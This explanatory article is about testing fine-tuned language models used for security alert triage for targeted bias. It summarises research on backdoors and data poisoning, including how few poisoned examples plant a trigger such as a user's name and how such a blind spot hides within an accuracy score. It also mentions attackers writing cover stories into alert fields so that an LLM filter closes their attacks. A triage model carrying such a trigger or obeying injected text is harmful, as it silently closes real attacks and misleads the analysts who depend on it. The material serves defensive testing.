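# Testing fine-tuned language models in security automation for targeted bias

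## Security alerts, fine-tuned models and targeted bias

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, now do some routine computer security work, such as sorting alerts, classifying suspicious scripts and reviewing code. Many are fine-tuned, which means someone has trained a general model further on security examples. Such a model can answer well on average and still make the same mistake every time a case concerns a particular user, machine or product. This is a targeted bias, a systematic error that a model makes for one source or condition but not for otherwise equal cases. A source is whatever a log or file gives as an input's origin, such as a user account, host, address, product, log system, code author or component supplier. The bias does most harm where a model's answer ends an investigation, as it can when the model sorts alerts.

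### The path of one alert

Larger organisations run a security operations centre (SOC), a unit that watches their networks and computers for attacks. Its detection tools raise tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction turn out to be real compromises, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026). Many of the others come from rules that correctly detect activity that looks suspicious but is normal in that company. First-line staff therefore triage the alerts, deciding which ones an analyst should see and which to close.

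Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built a pipeline that processes reports from security monitoring software in a simulated company. For example, the software might report that a process called Mimikatz.exe, a well-known tool for stealing Windows passwords, ran on a company laptop, along with the user, the machine and the time. The first stage adds up weak signals about the same person or device and raises an alert once the risk is high enough. A language model then receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and context such as who owns the device. It returns a verdict, a confidence and a list of the events it relied on. In the basic version, a "benign" verdict with a confidence of 0.7 or more closes the alert. Canale also tested versions with tighter limits on what the model may close.

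If the model wrongly labels an alert "malicious", an analyst opens it, loses some time and finds the mistake. An alert wrongly labelled "benign" is closed without being sent to anyone, and Tsegai and colleagues note that a closed alert may get no further review. The mistake produces no ticket or complaint, and its log entry looks like the thousands of others for alerts the model closed correctly that day.

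An attack often raises several alerts, so analysts may still catch it after one alert is wrongly closed. Canale therefore counts closed attack alerts separately from lost attacks, which are detected attacks with no alert left in the analysts' queue. When the model's errors are random, there is a fair chance that the next alert about the attack will reach the analysts. But if the error is tied to the user's name, the model will wrongly close every alert about the attack that carries that name.

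### Six terms

A model's behaviour sits in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other terms that a tester needs are these:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The model from which somebody made a fine-tuned model | A general model that a team downloads before training it on any alerts |
| Fine-tuning | Further training of an existing model on a narrower task | Training on several thousand old alerts, each with the analyst's verdict |
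| LoRA adapter | A small set of added weights that fine-tunes a model without altering the original ones | A small file that a team loads on top of its model to classify scripts |
| False positive | A harmless case that the model calls malicious | The model reports a nightly backup as data theft |
| Miss rate | The share of malicious cases that the model calls benign | The model closes 10 of 50 real attack alerts from one host: 20% |
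| Trigger | The feature of an input that switches a hidden behaviour on | The name of the backup account in the "user" field |

### What counts as targeted bias

A model that misses 3% of attacks from most accounts but 90% from the backup account has a targeted bias, whether or not anyone intended it. A model that misses 20% of attacks from every account has a problem, but not a targeted bias. Researchers call a deliberately planted bias a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reserve that term for malicious behaviour that appears only under very specific conditions, such as a trigger phrase in the prompt. A backdoor triggered by a source's name is a targeted bias.

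Targeted bias is easy to confuse with a general weakness at spotting attacks, which is common. Tsegai and colleagues tested five standard ways of organising a language model's investigation on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to a recorded attack. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst 70.2%. Often the model had searched the logs, found no records and closed the alert for that reason. The researchers' own redesign cut the misses to 3.1%, so the weakness can be fixed, but a tester has to allow for it. When a model misses four in ten attacks across all hosts, a single miss on one host is poor evidence that the model treats that host differently.

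Social bias, the unfair treatment of groups of people, differs from targeted bias. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed security staff who had seen social bias in phishing detection, where models flagged messages for their broken English. A targeted bias can concern a printer or a log format, so a model that treats all groups of people alike may still treat everything from one server as safe.

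An attacker can also slip instructions or excuses into the input at run time. Canale found that a language model working as a filter erased 31–44% of the attacks it saw, and more when the attacker had written a cover story into a field that the model reads. This can work even on a model with no targeted bias. A targeted bias is already in the weights, so cleaning the input does little about it. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) describe a model whose hidden behaviour starts when the system date reaches a certain year. They argue that a filter cannot remove such an ordinary cue unless the defender already knows that it is the trigger. A user name is just as hard to filter out, because it belongs in the alert.

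### How the bias gets in

A team may download a biased model without knowing it. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a team that is satisfied with the triage model it runs on its own machines, but switches to a fine-tuned version with a better benchmark score. The new version dismisses every alert from one user, "Alice". Public hubs make such switches easy. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) counts hundreds of thousands of community-made LoRA adapters on the hub Hugging Face alone, including security classifiers, and notes that users often deploy them after only a quick check.

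An update from an honest supplier can still carry the fault. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text that was 0.1% poisoned, then gave them clean further training, as a careful supplier would. The trigger was an ordinary string, a file path containing a certain company's name. When it was present, the largest model issued the planted command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of requests. Without it, the command almost never appeared. A rare, artificial trigger worked far less well (10.5%), and the effect weakened at very low rates of poison. The models were small, and the hidden behaviour was a command rather than a verdict on an alert. Still, a supplier's clean fine-tuning data doesn't guarantee that the underlying model is clean. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by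 Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), also describes backdoors that stay dormant until the customer fine-tunes the model, though researchers have shown this only in models of up to three billion weights.

The training records themselves may be bad. Li and colleagues point to crowdsourced and community-made datasets, which are hard to vet. Souly and colleagues point to outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. For a security team, the equivalent would be a batch of old alerts in which someone has changed the verdicts for one account.

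A model may learn a bias even from correct records. One manager told Thurner and colleagues about a model that kept flagging the nightly backups, which are large encrypted transfers at odd hours and look like data theft. The obvious fix is to train the model on the team's own history, in which analysts correctly closed every one of those alerts. Conventional tools already do something similar. Canale's pipeline, for example, learns which detection rules fire on which accounts during harmless activity and suppresses those alerts. But a model trained on the team's history may learn that the backup account is harmless, rather than that backups are. It would then also treat the activity of anyone who stole the account's password as harmless.

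*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "imperfect curation" for the general problem, which can occur without an attacker. If a kind of case is malicious half the time, but the training data contains many extra examples of it that are all correctly labelled benign, the model may learn to treat such cases as nearly always benign. The paper's experiment tested political bias. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI models of that time, scored close to the maximum for bias after training on a set of 5,000 examples with at most 100 slanted answers about Joe Biden mixed in. Applying this result to security alerts is an inference, though a small one.

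### How few examples suffice

The effect of poisoned training data depends on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues tested this on models of 600 million to 13 billion weights, using a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also hardly changed the effect of a given number of poisoned ones.

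Newer experiments agree on that, but they disagree widely on the number.

| Work | Behaviour behind the trigger | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish (models trained from scratch) | 100 | 250 |
| Lelle | Verdict "benign" on a malicious prompt (adapter, 1.5 billion weights) | 10 | 25 |
| Lelle | The same (adapter, 7 billion weights) | 5 (works 58% of the time) | 15 |
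| Pallakonda and colleagues | A hidden extra action beside the correct one (4 billion weights) | Under 750 | About 1,000, in most runs |

Much of the variation in attack success seems to depend on the behaviour being targeted. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks (2026)* reports that 100 poisoned samples gave at least 99% success in some of its scenarios, while others stayed under 8% at double the poisoning rate. Success also varied by chance. In one setting tested by Pallakonda and colleagues, four training runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

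The adapter experiment is the closest match for triage because its backdoor, like a targeted bias, flips the verdict when a certain string is present. Lelle added the 25 poisoned examples to a small dataset of 546 clean ones. Another trigger phrase reached only 79% at the same count, so the number needed can vary. Larger models may need fewer. Bowen and colleagues compared 24 models and found that larger ones mostly picked up bad behaviour faster, although the Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend. It is safer for testers to assume that a few dozen records can be enough. An account that raises two harmless alerts a day supplies 60 in a month.

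Adding clean training data can even make targeted bias worse. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers addressed to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but they were written by another copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts mentioning Michael and to none of the others. They suggest that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training on those lists alone ties the tendency to answer in German to the task. The clean lists show the same task without that tendency, so training ties it to the name instead. The effect still requires enough poisoned examples. In a similar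 experiment, cutting them from 600 to 100 almost eliminated it. An alert history already provides the same contrast, because it contains many alerts from users other than the target.

### What security staff expect

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026: seven analysts, nine engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three "red teamers", who attack their own organisation to find its gaps. The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average. Participants sketched an ideal workflow with a language model, argued against their own sketch and rated five risks. All were volunteers with some experience of language models, and most worked in Western Europe. The study shows the range of opinion well but is a poor basis for estimating how common each opinion is.

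Participants thought triage by comparison with past alerts was feasible and valuable, but a majority wanted a model that assists analysts rather than one that works autonomously. None of them used such a system yet. One analyst had tried a model for triage and found it too generic. The security chief of a very large company had automated part of the work, including alerts about accounts that log in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost all interviews because it leads to missed attacks. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Most participants would rather have a model that raises too many alarms than one that misses attacks.

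Few participants, however, worried about bias. One thought that a technical system has no bias unless somebody builds it in. The wording of the risk card may have contributed, since the phrase "unfair decisions and prioritizations" sounds like social bias. Participants did bring up data poisoning unprompted.

Many participants suggested fine-tuning as a way to fix generic answers, but none had done it. They lacked the data, the money or the expertise, and one expected to buy something "plug-and-play". If that is typical, most fine-tuned triage models will come from outside the organizations that use them, and the teams testing them will not have the training records.

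### What a tester may have

Someone who rents a model as a service sees only its outputs, which is enough to run test cases and count the verdicts. Some services also return the probability of each possible answer, which can show a shift towards "benign" before the verdict changes. Li and colleagues treat access to these probabilities as a separate level, above access to text alone and below access to the weights of an adapter or the whole model. Methods that need less access are easier to use but usually find less.

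A team that downloads a fine-tuned model has its weights, and normally the base model too, so it can examine what the fine-tuning changed. Lelle assumes a defender in this position who also knows the adapter's stated task but doesn't have the training data or know the trigger. Knowing the stated task helps the defender recognize unexpected changes. If the supplier says the model learned to close backup alerts, the defender would expect changes in how it handles those alerts, but not in how it handles alerts from one employee. Some methods also require a clean fine-tune, a control model trained by the same recipe on data known to lack the bias. Pallakonda and colleagues think this requirement is realistic for model hubs and safety teams, but not for ordinary users.

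Only those who did the fine-tuning themselves, or have a very open supplier, have the training data. They can count how many alerts from each source are labelled benign and closely examine any source with no malicious examples. They should check all the records together, because Clarke and colleagues found in experiments that a batch with almost no effect by itself can plant a backdoor when combined with the rest.

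## Why a good accuracy score does not clear a model

In Karlsen and Eilertsen's scenario, a team ran its old model on live alerts for a few months and found that almost no real attacks slipped through. It then adopted the "Alice" model, which had different weights, so the only evidence about the new model was its benchmark score. Such a score is usually an aggregate accuracy, the share of right answers over a whole test set, regardless of the source of each case. The experiment behind the scenario shows that accuracy can be badly misleading, though perhaps not in the way its authors thought.

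### The "Alice" experiment

Karlsen and Eilertsen wrote synthetic alerts with three fields: a user's name, a line of text and a label. A typical line was a report of Mimikatz.exe on a computer. They built three datasets, and the paper gives the totals and the ratio of training to test data, so the other counts can be calculated.

| Dataset | Contents | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 850 benign and 150 malicious alerts, correctly labelled | 900 | 100 |
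| Alice | 200 malicious alerts from Alice, all labelled benign | 100 | 100 |
| Poisoned | The clean dataset plus 100 of Alice's alerts | 990 | 110 |

The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen3 with 4 billion. During training, each model could give only two answers, "1" for benign and "2" for malicious, and its weights were adjusted based on that answer alone. They trained one copy of each model on the clean dataset and another on the poisoned one. They then measured each copy's accuracy on a general test set and, separately, the share of Alice's malicious alerts that it labeled benign.

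| Model | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 | Accuracy, Qwen3 | Alice's alerts called benign, Llama 3.1 | Alice's alerts called benign, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean fine-tune | 96% | 86% | 20% | 71% |
| Poisoned fine-tune | 82.7% | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |

Both poisoned models dismissed every alert from Alice, yet their accuracy was about four and a half times that of the base models. A team that looked only at accuracy would replace the base models with the poisoned ones. Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that a few poisoned examples can raise a model's overall score while creating a blind spot for one user, and that validation has to test more than accuracy.

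### A simpler explanation of the scores

The advice is sound, but the scores may not show a targeted bias. In the clean dataset, 85% of the alerts are benign, so a program that always answers "benign" scores about 85%. Both poisoned models scored slightly lower than that.

On a test set of 100 alerts, every score is a whole percentage, like 18.0%, 96% and 86%. 82.7% and 17.3% are therefore impossible there, but they fit the 110 test alerts of the poisoned dataset, where 91 right answers make 82.7% and 19 make 17.3%. Those two counts add up to 110, so each poisoned model seems to have got as many alerts right as the base Qwen3 got wrong. This would happen if 91 of the test alerts were labelled "benign" and 19 "malicious", the base model always answered "malicious" and the poisoned models always answered "benign". A random tenth of the poisoned dataset would contain about 15 alerts labelled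 malicious, and 19 is within the normal range.

Other figures support the same conclusion. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a base model at 18% must have called nearly every benign alert malicious. A model that calls everything malicious gets 0% for any user, including Alice, so the 0% in the first row is weak evidence for Karlsen and Eilertsen's view that the base models had no prior bias. Two different models also ended up with identical accuracy after poisoning, which is odd. Llama's accuracy fell by 13 points, which a bias confined to Alice should not cause. If the 110 test alerts came from the poisoned dataset, about ten of them were Alice's and falsely labelled "benign", so dismissing them counted as correct.

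All this is an inference from rounded scores. The paper gives no confusion matrix (a table that counts right and wrong answers separately for malicious and benign cases) and does not say which test set each score used. Other combinations of errors could also produce 91 right answers. Another reason for doubt is that 150 of the 250 malicious alerts in the poisoned dataset had the correct label, so the data gave even a model that ignored names some basis for labeling such alerts malicious. Still, a model trained on few examples can default to the most common answer, and the clean Qwen3 already did so to a large extent.

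By the same arithmetic, the clean fine-tunes probably missed Alice's attacks about as often as they missed everyone else's, although Karlsen and Eilertsen attribute Qwen3's 71% to a difficulty with Alice's alerts in particular. Suppose that 18 of the 100 clean test alerts were malicious, as the base Llama's score suggests. A model that missed 71% of those and made no other mistakes would score 87%, and one that missed 20% would score 96%. The actual scores were 86% and 96%.

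### The missing control

The researchers could have settled the question with one extra run, by giving the poisoned models Alice's 100 malicious test alerts again under other names. This is a swap test, in which the tester runs the same case twice and changes only the source.

| Same malicious alerts under other names | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| The poisoned model catches nearly all of them | A targeted bias for Alice, as the paper concludes |
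| It calls nearly all of them benign | A model that closes everything, with no special treatment of Alice |
| It misses about as many as the clean fine-tune does | A targeted bias on top of a general weakness |

In the last case, the size of the targeted bias is the difference between the two miss rates. That difference could be at most 80 percentage points for Llama and 29 for Qwen3, because Qwen3's clean version already missed 71% of Alice's attacks. When the control model is bad at the task, the comparison can show only a small effect from the poison.

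The Alice test set is also limited because all its alerts are malicious. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), whose own test set contains only vulnerable code, explains how this affects the usual scores. With no harmless cases, there can be no false alarms, so precision, the share of reported problems that are real, is always 100%, and accuracy equals the share of problems found. A model that calls every piece of code vulnerable would get a perfect score. In the Alice test, a model that flags every alert likewise looks perfect, while one that closes every alert looks fully poisoned. Adding some of Alice's harmless alerts would reveal that the first model flags everything, but revealing that the second closes everything would require malicious alerts from other users.

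A security team's first staged attack will expose a model that closes every alert, whoever the target is, but a model that misses only attacks involving Alice will pass unless the exercise involves her. The paper's practical warning applies to both, since accuracy made each dangerous model look like an improvement.

### The constant-answer check

Before interpreting an accuracy score, a tester should work out what a model would score on the same test set by giving the same answer to every case. This takes one division, and the result depends heavily on the mix of cases.

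The mix of malicious and benign alerts in a real alert stream can be very uneven. Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts recorded over four years at a US supercomputing centre (*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*). About 0.01% of the alerts belonged to successful attacks. At least another 27% came from failed attacks, so the accuracy of a model that always gives the same answer depends on whether the labels count those as malicious. The centre's open research network is unlike most company networks, and the mix will differ on other networks.

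| Test set or alert stream | Malicious | Score for always answering "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| Karlsen and Eilertsen, clean dataset | 15% | 85% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, test alerts | 18% | 82% |
| Yang and colleagues, successful attacks only | about 0.01% | about 99.99% |
| Yang and colleagues, failed attacks included | at least 27% | at most 73% |

When only 0.01% of alerts are malicious, a useful model can score lower than a useless one. Suppose one alert in 10,000 is malicious. A model that catches it and wrongly flags 1% of the rest cuts the analysts' queue to about 101 alerts, and its accuracy is 99%. A model that closes every alert misses the attack and scores 99.99%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists unsuitable performance measures among ten common mistakes in the field and describes a single value such as accuracy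 as insufficient for a detection system. It also recommends comparing any complex model with simple ones, the simplest of which always gives the same answer.

Even a strong model can score barely above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. *From Description to Score* (2025) tested language models on rating the severity of software flaws. One of the ratings, for how complex an attack would have to be, is "low" in 83% of cases. GPT-5, the best model on that rating, beat the baseline by less than 1%.

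Models sometimes give the same answer every time in alert triage. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) gave four models a vague alert and a short summary of a web server's logs. Each model did 100 runs with logs from a period with an attack and 100 with logs from a quiet period. Google's Gemma 3 called the alert benign in every run, often without giving reasons, so its accuracy was 100% on the quiet period and 0% on the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time. Its accuracy on the attack was also 0%, but its answers would have sent every alert to an analyst, whereas Gemma's would have closed them all. A tester should therefore count how often the model gives each answer, as well as how often it is right.

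A model that gives the same answer in every test case may answer differently when it has more evidence. When Eilertsen and colleagues let the same models search the logs before deciding, Gemma called 81% of the attack runs malicious and only 4% benign. The short summary had evidently given it too little evidence. A tester who gets the same answer every time should first check that the test cases contain enough evidence to support a different one.

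A model that always answers "malicious" will meet any target that only limits missed attacks. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, analyses a related problem in systems that either label an attack automatically or leave it to a human. The rate of harmful automatic decisions is the share of alerts on which the system acts, multiplied by its error rate on those alerts. A system can meet a 1% limit on this rate by never acting, or by acting on 1% of alerts and getting every one of them wrong. A conventional classifier that Li tested met its limit in one training run without automating a single alert, although 20 further runs produced no confirmed repeat. Li proposes also setting a minimum for the share of alerts on which the system acts.

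For triage, the equivalent is to report the miss rate together with the share of alerts that the model closes. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, describes the aim as closing as many alerts as possible while keeping the miss rate within a tolerable limit, typically under 2%. A model that flags every alert has a miss rate of zero but closes no alerts, so reporting both figures shows that it is not a good model.

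Anyone who wants a single number can use balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall (the share of malicious cases that the model calls malicious) and specificity (the share of benign cases that it calls benign). Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *Balanced Accuracy* for choosing between classifiers that judge the output of language models. A model that gives the same answer for every case scores 50%, whatever the mix of malicious and benign cases. If the explanation above is right, the base and poisoned models in the Alice experiment both had a balanced accuracy of 50%, and the apparent improvement disappears.

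An example from Collot and colleagues shows how accuracy can favour the wrong classifier even when neither classifier always gives the same answer. Among 1,000 cases with 83 violations, one classifier missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms. The other missed 36 and raised 69. The second has higher accuracy (90% against 85%) but lower balanced accuracy (75% against 81%). In alert triage, where a miss usually does far more harm than a false alarm, choosing by accuracy would mean accepting nearly twice as many misses. Balanced accuracy doesn't fully reflect that difference in harm either, because it gives equal weight to the share of violations caught and the share of non-violations correctly identified.

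### How one blind spot disappears in an average

A model can easily pass the constant-answer check and still miss every malicious alert from one source. Suppose a test set has 10,000 alerts, 10% of them malicious, spread evenly over 500 users. Each user then has 20 alerts, two of them malicious. A model that starts missing every malicious alert from one user makes at most two additional mistakes. Its accuracy falls by at most 2 in 10,000, or 0.02 percentage points, and its recall by at most 2 in 1,000, or 0.2 points.

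Chance alone moves the score by much more than the blind spot does. At an accuracy of 95% on 10,000 alerts, the standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by chance, is the square root of 0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000, or about 0.22 percentage points. The blind spot lowers the score by 0.02 points, less than a tenth of that. For this loss to equal two standard errors, the test set would need about 4.75 million alerts.

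The loss of accuracy equals the source's share of all alerts, times the share of its alerts that are malicious, times the rise in its miss rate. The loss of recall equals the source's share of the malicious alerts times the rise in its miss rate. If 10% of each source's alerts are malicious, a model that starts missing all the malicious alerts from a server that raises 2% of the alerts loses 0.2 points of accuracy, which is still about one standard error. If the source is a log system that supplies a fifth of the alerts, the model loses 2 points, and a careful team might notice that. Accuracy therefore has some power to reveal a bias for a very large source, but almost none to reveal a bias for an individual user.

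Fine-tuning makes a targeted bias even harder to see in the accuracy score, because it usually improves the model elsewhere. Suppose the new version gets two more of the target's alerts wrong but gains one point of accuracy on about 10,000 alerts from everyone else. Those alerts add about 100 right answers, so the overall score rises and the new version looks better than the old one.

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes the same effect in a different field, the use of language models to imitate survey respondents. Accuracy over a full sample is a weighted average in which the largest groups dominate, so a model can do badly on a small group with almost no effect on its score. In security, the weights also depend on where past attacks occurred. A user who has never been attacked contributes no malicious alerts to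 the test set, so failing to detect attacks on that user does not lower the model's score.

### Test sets with the same fault as the training data

Testers often set aside part of a dataset for testing and train on the rest. If the labels are wrong for one source, they are wrong in both parts, and a model scores higher for learning the bias. This may have happened with the ten or so mislabelled alerts in the Alice experiment. With correct labels, dismissing all ten would have lowered a model's accuracy by about nine points.

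Correct labels do not solve the problem if the selection of cases is lopsided. Arp and colleagues describe a detector trained on data in which many attacks come from one part of the network. The detector may learn the address range instead of the signs of an attack. It would then score well on test data from the same collection but miss the same attack from anywhere else. They found such spurious correlations in 20% of the 30 security papers they reviewed. The backup account described earlier is the reverse case, because all its past alerts were harmless. A model that has learned to treat the account as safe makes no mistakes on those alerts.

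Ndichu and colleagues recommend training on older alerts and testing on newer ones, so that the model can't benefit from knowledge of the future. This split does not help here, because the newer alerts from the backup account are harmless too. The test set needs malicious alerts from that account, and if the account has never been attacked, someone has to create them.

Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone has considered this problem. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) checked 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences for nine common pitfalls, including poisoned data, spurious correlations and test data that leaks into training. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found in them. In one experiment, leaking a fifth of the test data into fine-tuning raised the F1 score, which combines precision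 and recall, by 0.08 to 0.11. Leakage can inflate a supplier's benchmark score in the same way.

### What recall and per-source results reveal

Other measures are better indicators of whether the model misses attacks from a particular source. The table gives their values for a model that always answers "benign" and for the example with 500 users.

| Measure | Always "benign", 15% malicious | One blind user among 500 |
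|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | Falls by 0.02 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | Falls by 0.1 points |
| Recall | 0% | Falls by 0.2 points |
| Miss rate for each source | 100% for every source | 100% for that user, based on two alerts |
| Highest miss rate of any source | 100% | 100%, but often 100% without any bias |

Recall is 100% minus the miss rate. A model that always answers "benign" has a recall of zero on malicious cases, even if its accuracy is high. Models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in recall. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026), conventional detectors had an accuracy of about 97% and a language model 98.4%. But on the critical class of cases, the conventional detectors had a recall of about 88% and the language model 96.3%, so the conventional detectors missed roughly three times as many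 critical cases.

Recall is still an average over sources, though. A 2% limit on misses would allow a model to miss every alert from ten of the 500 equally active users, provided that it caught everything else. Recall can also depend on a few machines that produce many alerts. In one break-in that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, the intruder set off about 1,100 alerts, and 1,069 of them were of the same type and concerned the same server. A model that recognised only those would have a recall of 97% for that attack. This is one reason to count lost attacks as well as missed alerts.

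A table of results for each source removes the averaging, but accuracy is a poor measure to use in it. If a model always answers "benign" for a user with 20 harmless alerts and no malicious ones, it scores 100% for that user, so the blind spot appears in the table as the best result. The table should instead give the number of malicious cases for each source, how many of them the model missed, and how many harmless cases it flagged. If a source has no malicious cases, its miss rate is unknown, and the table should leave that cell empty instead of showing a zero.

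Most of those cells will be empty when the test uses ordinary alerts. At the rate Yang and colleagues measured, a sample of 10,000 alerts contains about one from a successful attack. Even the artificial mix with 10% malicious alerts has only two malicious alerts per user. Few user accounts have 30 recorded attacks, and *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* warns that a group with 30 human respondents cannot support a strong claim in either direction.

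The same paper recommends reporting the result for the worst group beside the average, since that group is most likely to suffer from an error. This is a good summary for sources with plenty of malicious cases, such as a few large log systems, but it is unreliable when there are many small sources. Suppose an unbiased model misses 5% of attacks at random and each of 500 users has two malicious alerts. The chance that the model misses both alerts for a given user is 0.25%, but the chance that this happens to at least one of the 500 users is about 71%. A team that investigated the worst user after each test would usually be investigating a result due to chance.

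*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that commonly used measures of performance differences between groups are too large on average. The paper studies social groups, but the statistics apply to any groups. The gap between the best and worst group, for example, is inflated because it includes the random variation within each group, and the inflation is greater when groups are smaller. The paper proposes a corrected estimate that subtracts the variation expected from chance. In a test on census data, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant after this correction. The corrected estimate measures variation across all the groups together, so it can help a team decide whether its model is uneven in general, but it does not identify the one account that the model ignores.

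To estimate the miss rate for the backup account, a tester needs several dozen malicious alerts that name it. Most organisations will never collect that many by waiting for them to occur, and better statistics cannot make up for the missing cases.

### What accuracy is still good for

Accuracy is easy to measure and catches gross failures. The poisoned Llama scored 13 points below its clean counterpart, and a team that had both models would have had good reason to reject the poisoned one on that figure alone. The team in the scenario had only the base model for comparison, and it scored 18%, so almost any score would have looked good beside it. A sudden fall in accuracy after an update is also worth investigating before running more demanding tests.

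On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign cases, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On a test set with the same mix as the live alerts, accuracy estimates how often the model will be right in daily use. A manager can use this estimate and the number of false alarms to plan the analysts' workload. Neither use requires measuring the model's accuracy on individual sources.

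A good accuracy score cannot rule out a bias, because a well-made backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) therefore reports two separate numbers for each model. The models answer simple factual questions, and the backdoor makes them agree with a user's wrong suggestion when a certain phrase comes first. They answer about 88% of questions correctly without the phrase, as they would with no backdoor, but accept the wrong suggestion nearly every time when the phrase is present.

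## Building tests for each source

Since past alerts rarely contain enough attacks on each source, a tester has to build the cases for a swap test.

The basic idea is older than language models. In a matched-guise test, linguists play people recordings in different dialects or languages and ask them to judge the speakers. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to language models, using 2,019 pairs of tweets that mean the same thing in Standard American English and in African-American English. Fairness research has a formal counterpart called counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. It requires that a decision about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to another group.

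Software testers often don't know the right output for a given input. In metamorphic testing, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, they instead check how the output responds to a change in the input. For example, on a map of two-way roads, they can check that the shortest route from A to B is as long as the shortest route from B to A without knowing the correct length. A swap test applies the same reasoning to triage. If an alert reports a stolen password, changing the victim's name should not change the verdict.

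### Listing the sources

The list should come from the organisation's own records. Past alerts leave out every account and machine that has never raised one.

| Kind of source | Where to find the list | Easy to forget |
|---|---|---|
| Users and service accounts (accounts that programs use) | Staff directory | Disabled accounts, default names such as "Administrator" |
| Hosts and subnets (blocks of network addresses) | Equipment register, network plan | Printers, test machines, remote-access addresses |
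| Products and suppliers | Software inventory, purchasing records | Components inside other products |
| Detection rules and log systems | Settings of the alerting system | Old rule names that still appear in stored alerts |
| Code authors | Version control system | Bots that submit routine updates |

A large organisation will have thousands of entries, and the best order for testing them depends on where the model came from. If the team trained the model on its own alert history, the most likely targets are sources with many harmless alerts and no malicious ones. An attacker who poisons a model on a public hub usually doesn't know the names of its future users' staff, so names that occur in many organisations, such as products, log formats and default accounts, make more useful triggers. In either case, accounts with wide access belong near the top of the list, because a missed attack on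 them does the most damage.

### Collecting cases with certain labels

A tester must be able to justify each case's label without relying on the model or on old verdicts, which may contain the error being tested for. The surest way to get malicious alerts is to stage attacks in a test environment and save the alerts they trigger. Past incidents also work if investigators established exactly what the intruder did.

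Tests for code review are easier to build, because researchers have published many known flaws along with harmless versions of the same code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used 435 such pairs in C and C++. A team can also plant its own flaws. For an audit test, the consultancy Booz Allen wrote an application of about 700 lines with ten flaws.

Every malicious case should have a harmless counterpart that looks similar. A real overnight backup is a good counterpart to a staged theft of files. If all the harmless cases are obviously harmless, the tester learns little about false alarms.

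Most of the malicious cases should be ones that the model normally catches, because a new blind spot won't be visible in attacks that it already misses. Some should still be subtle, because a weak bias may appear only in those. Shahriar and colleagues found that changing a code author's description shifted detection by an average of 17 percentage points for flaws that require reasoning about how the program runs, and by 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern.

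### Swapping the source and nothing else

In a swap test, the new name has to replace the old one everywhere in the text. If an alert names Alice in the user field and also contains the file path C:\Users\Alice, changing only the field makes the alert contradict itself and may leave the trigger in place. Times, commands, the order of events and the model's settings stay the same.

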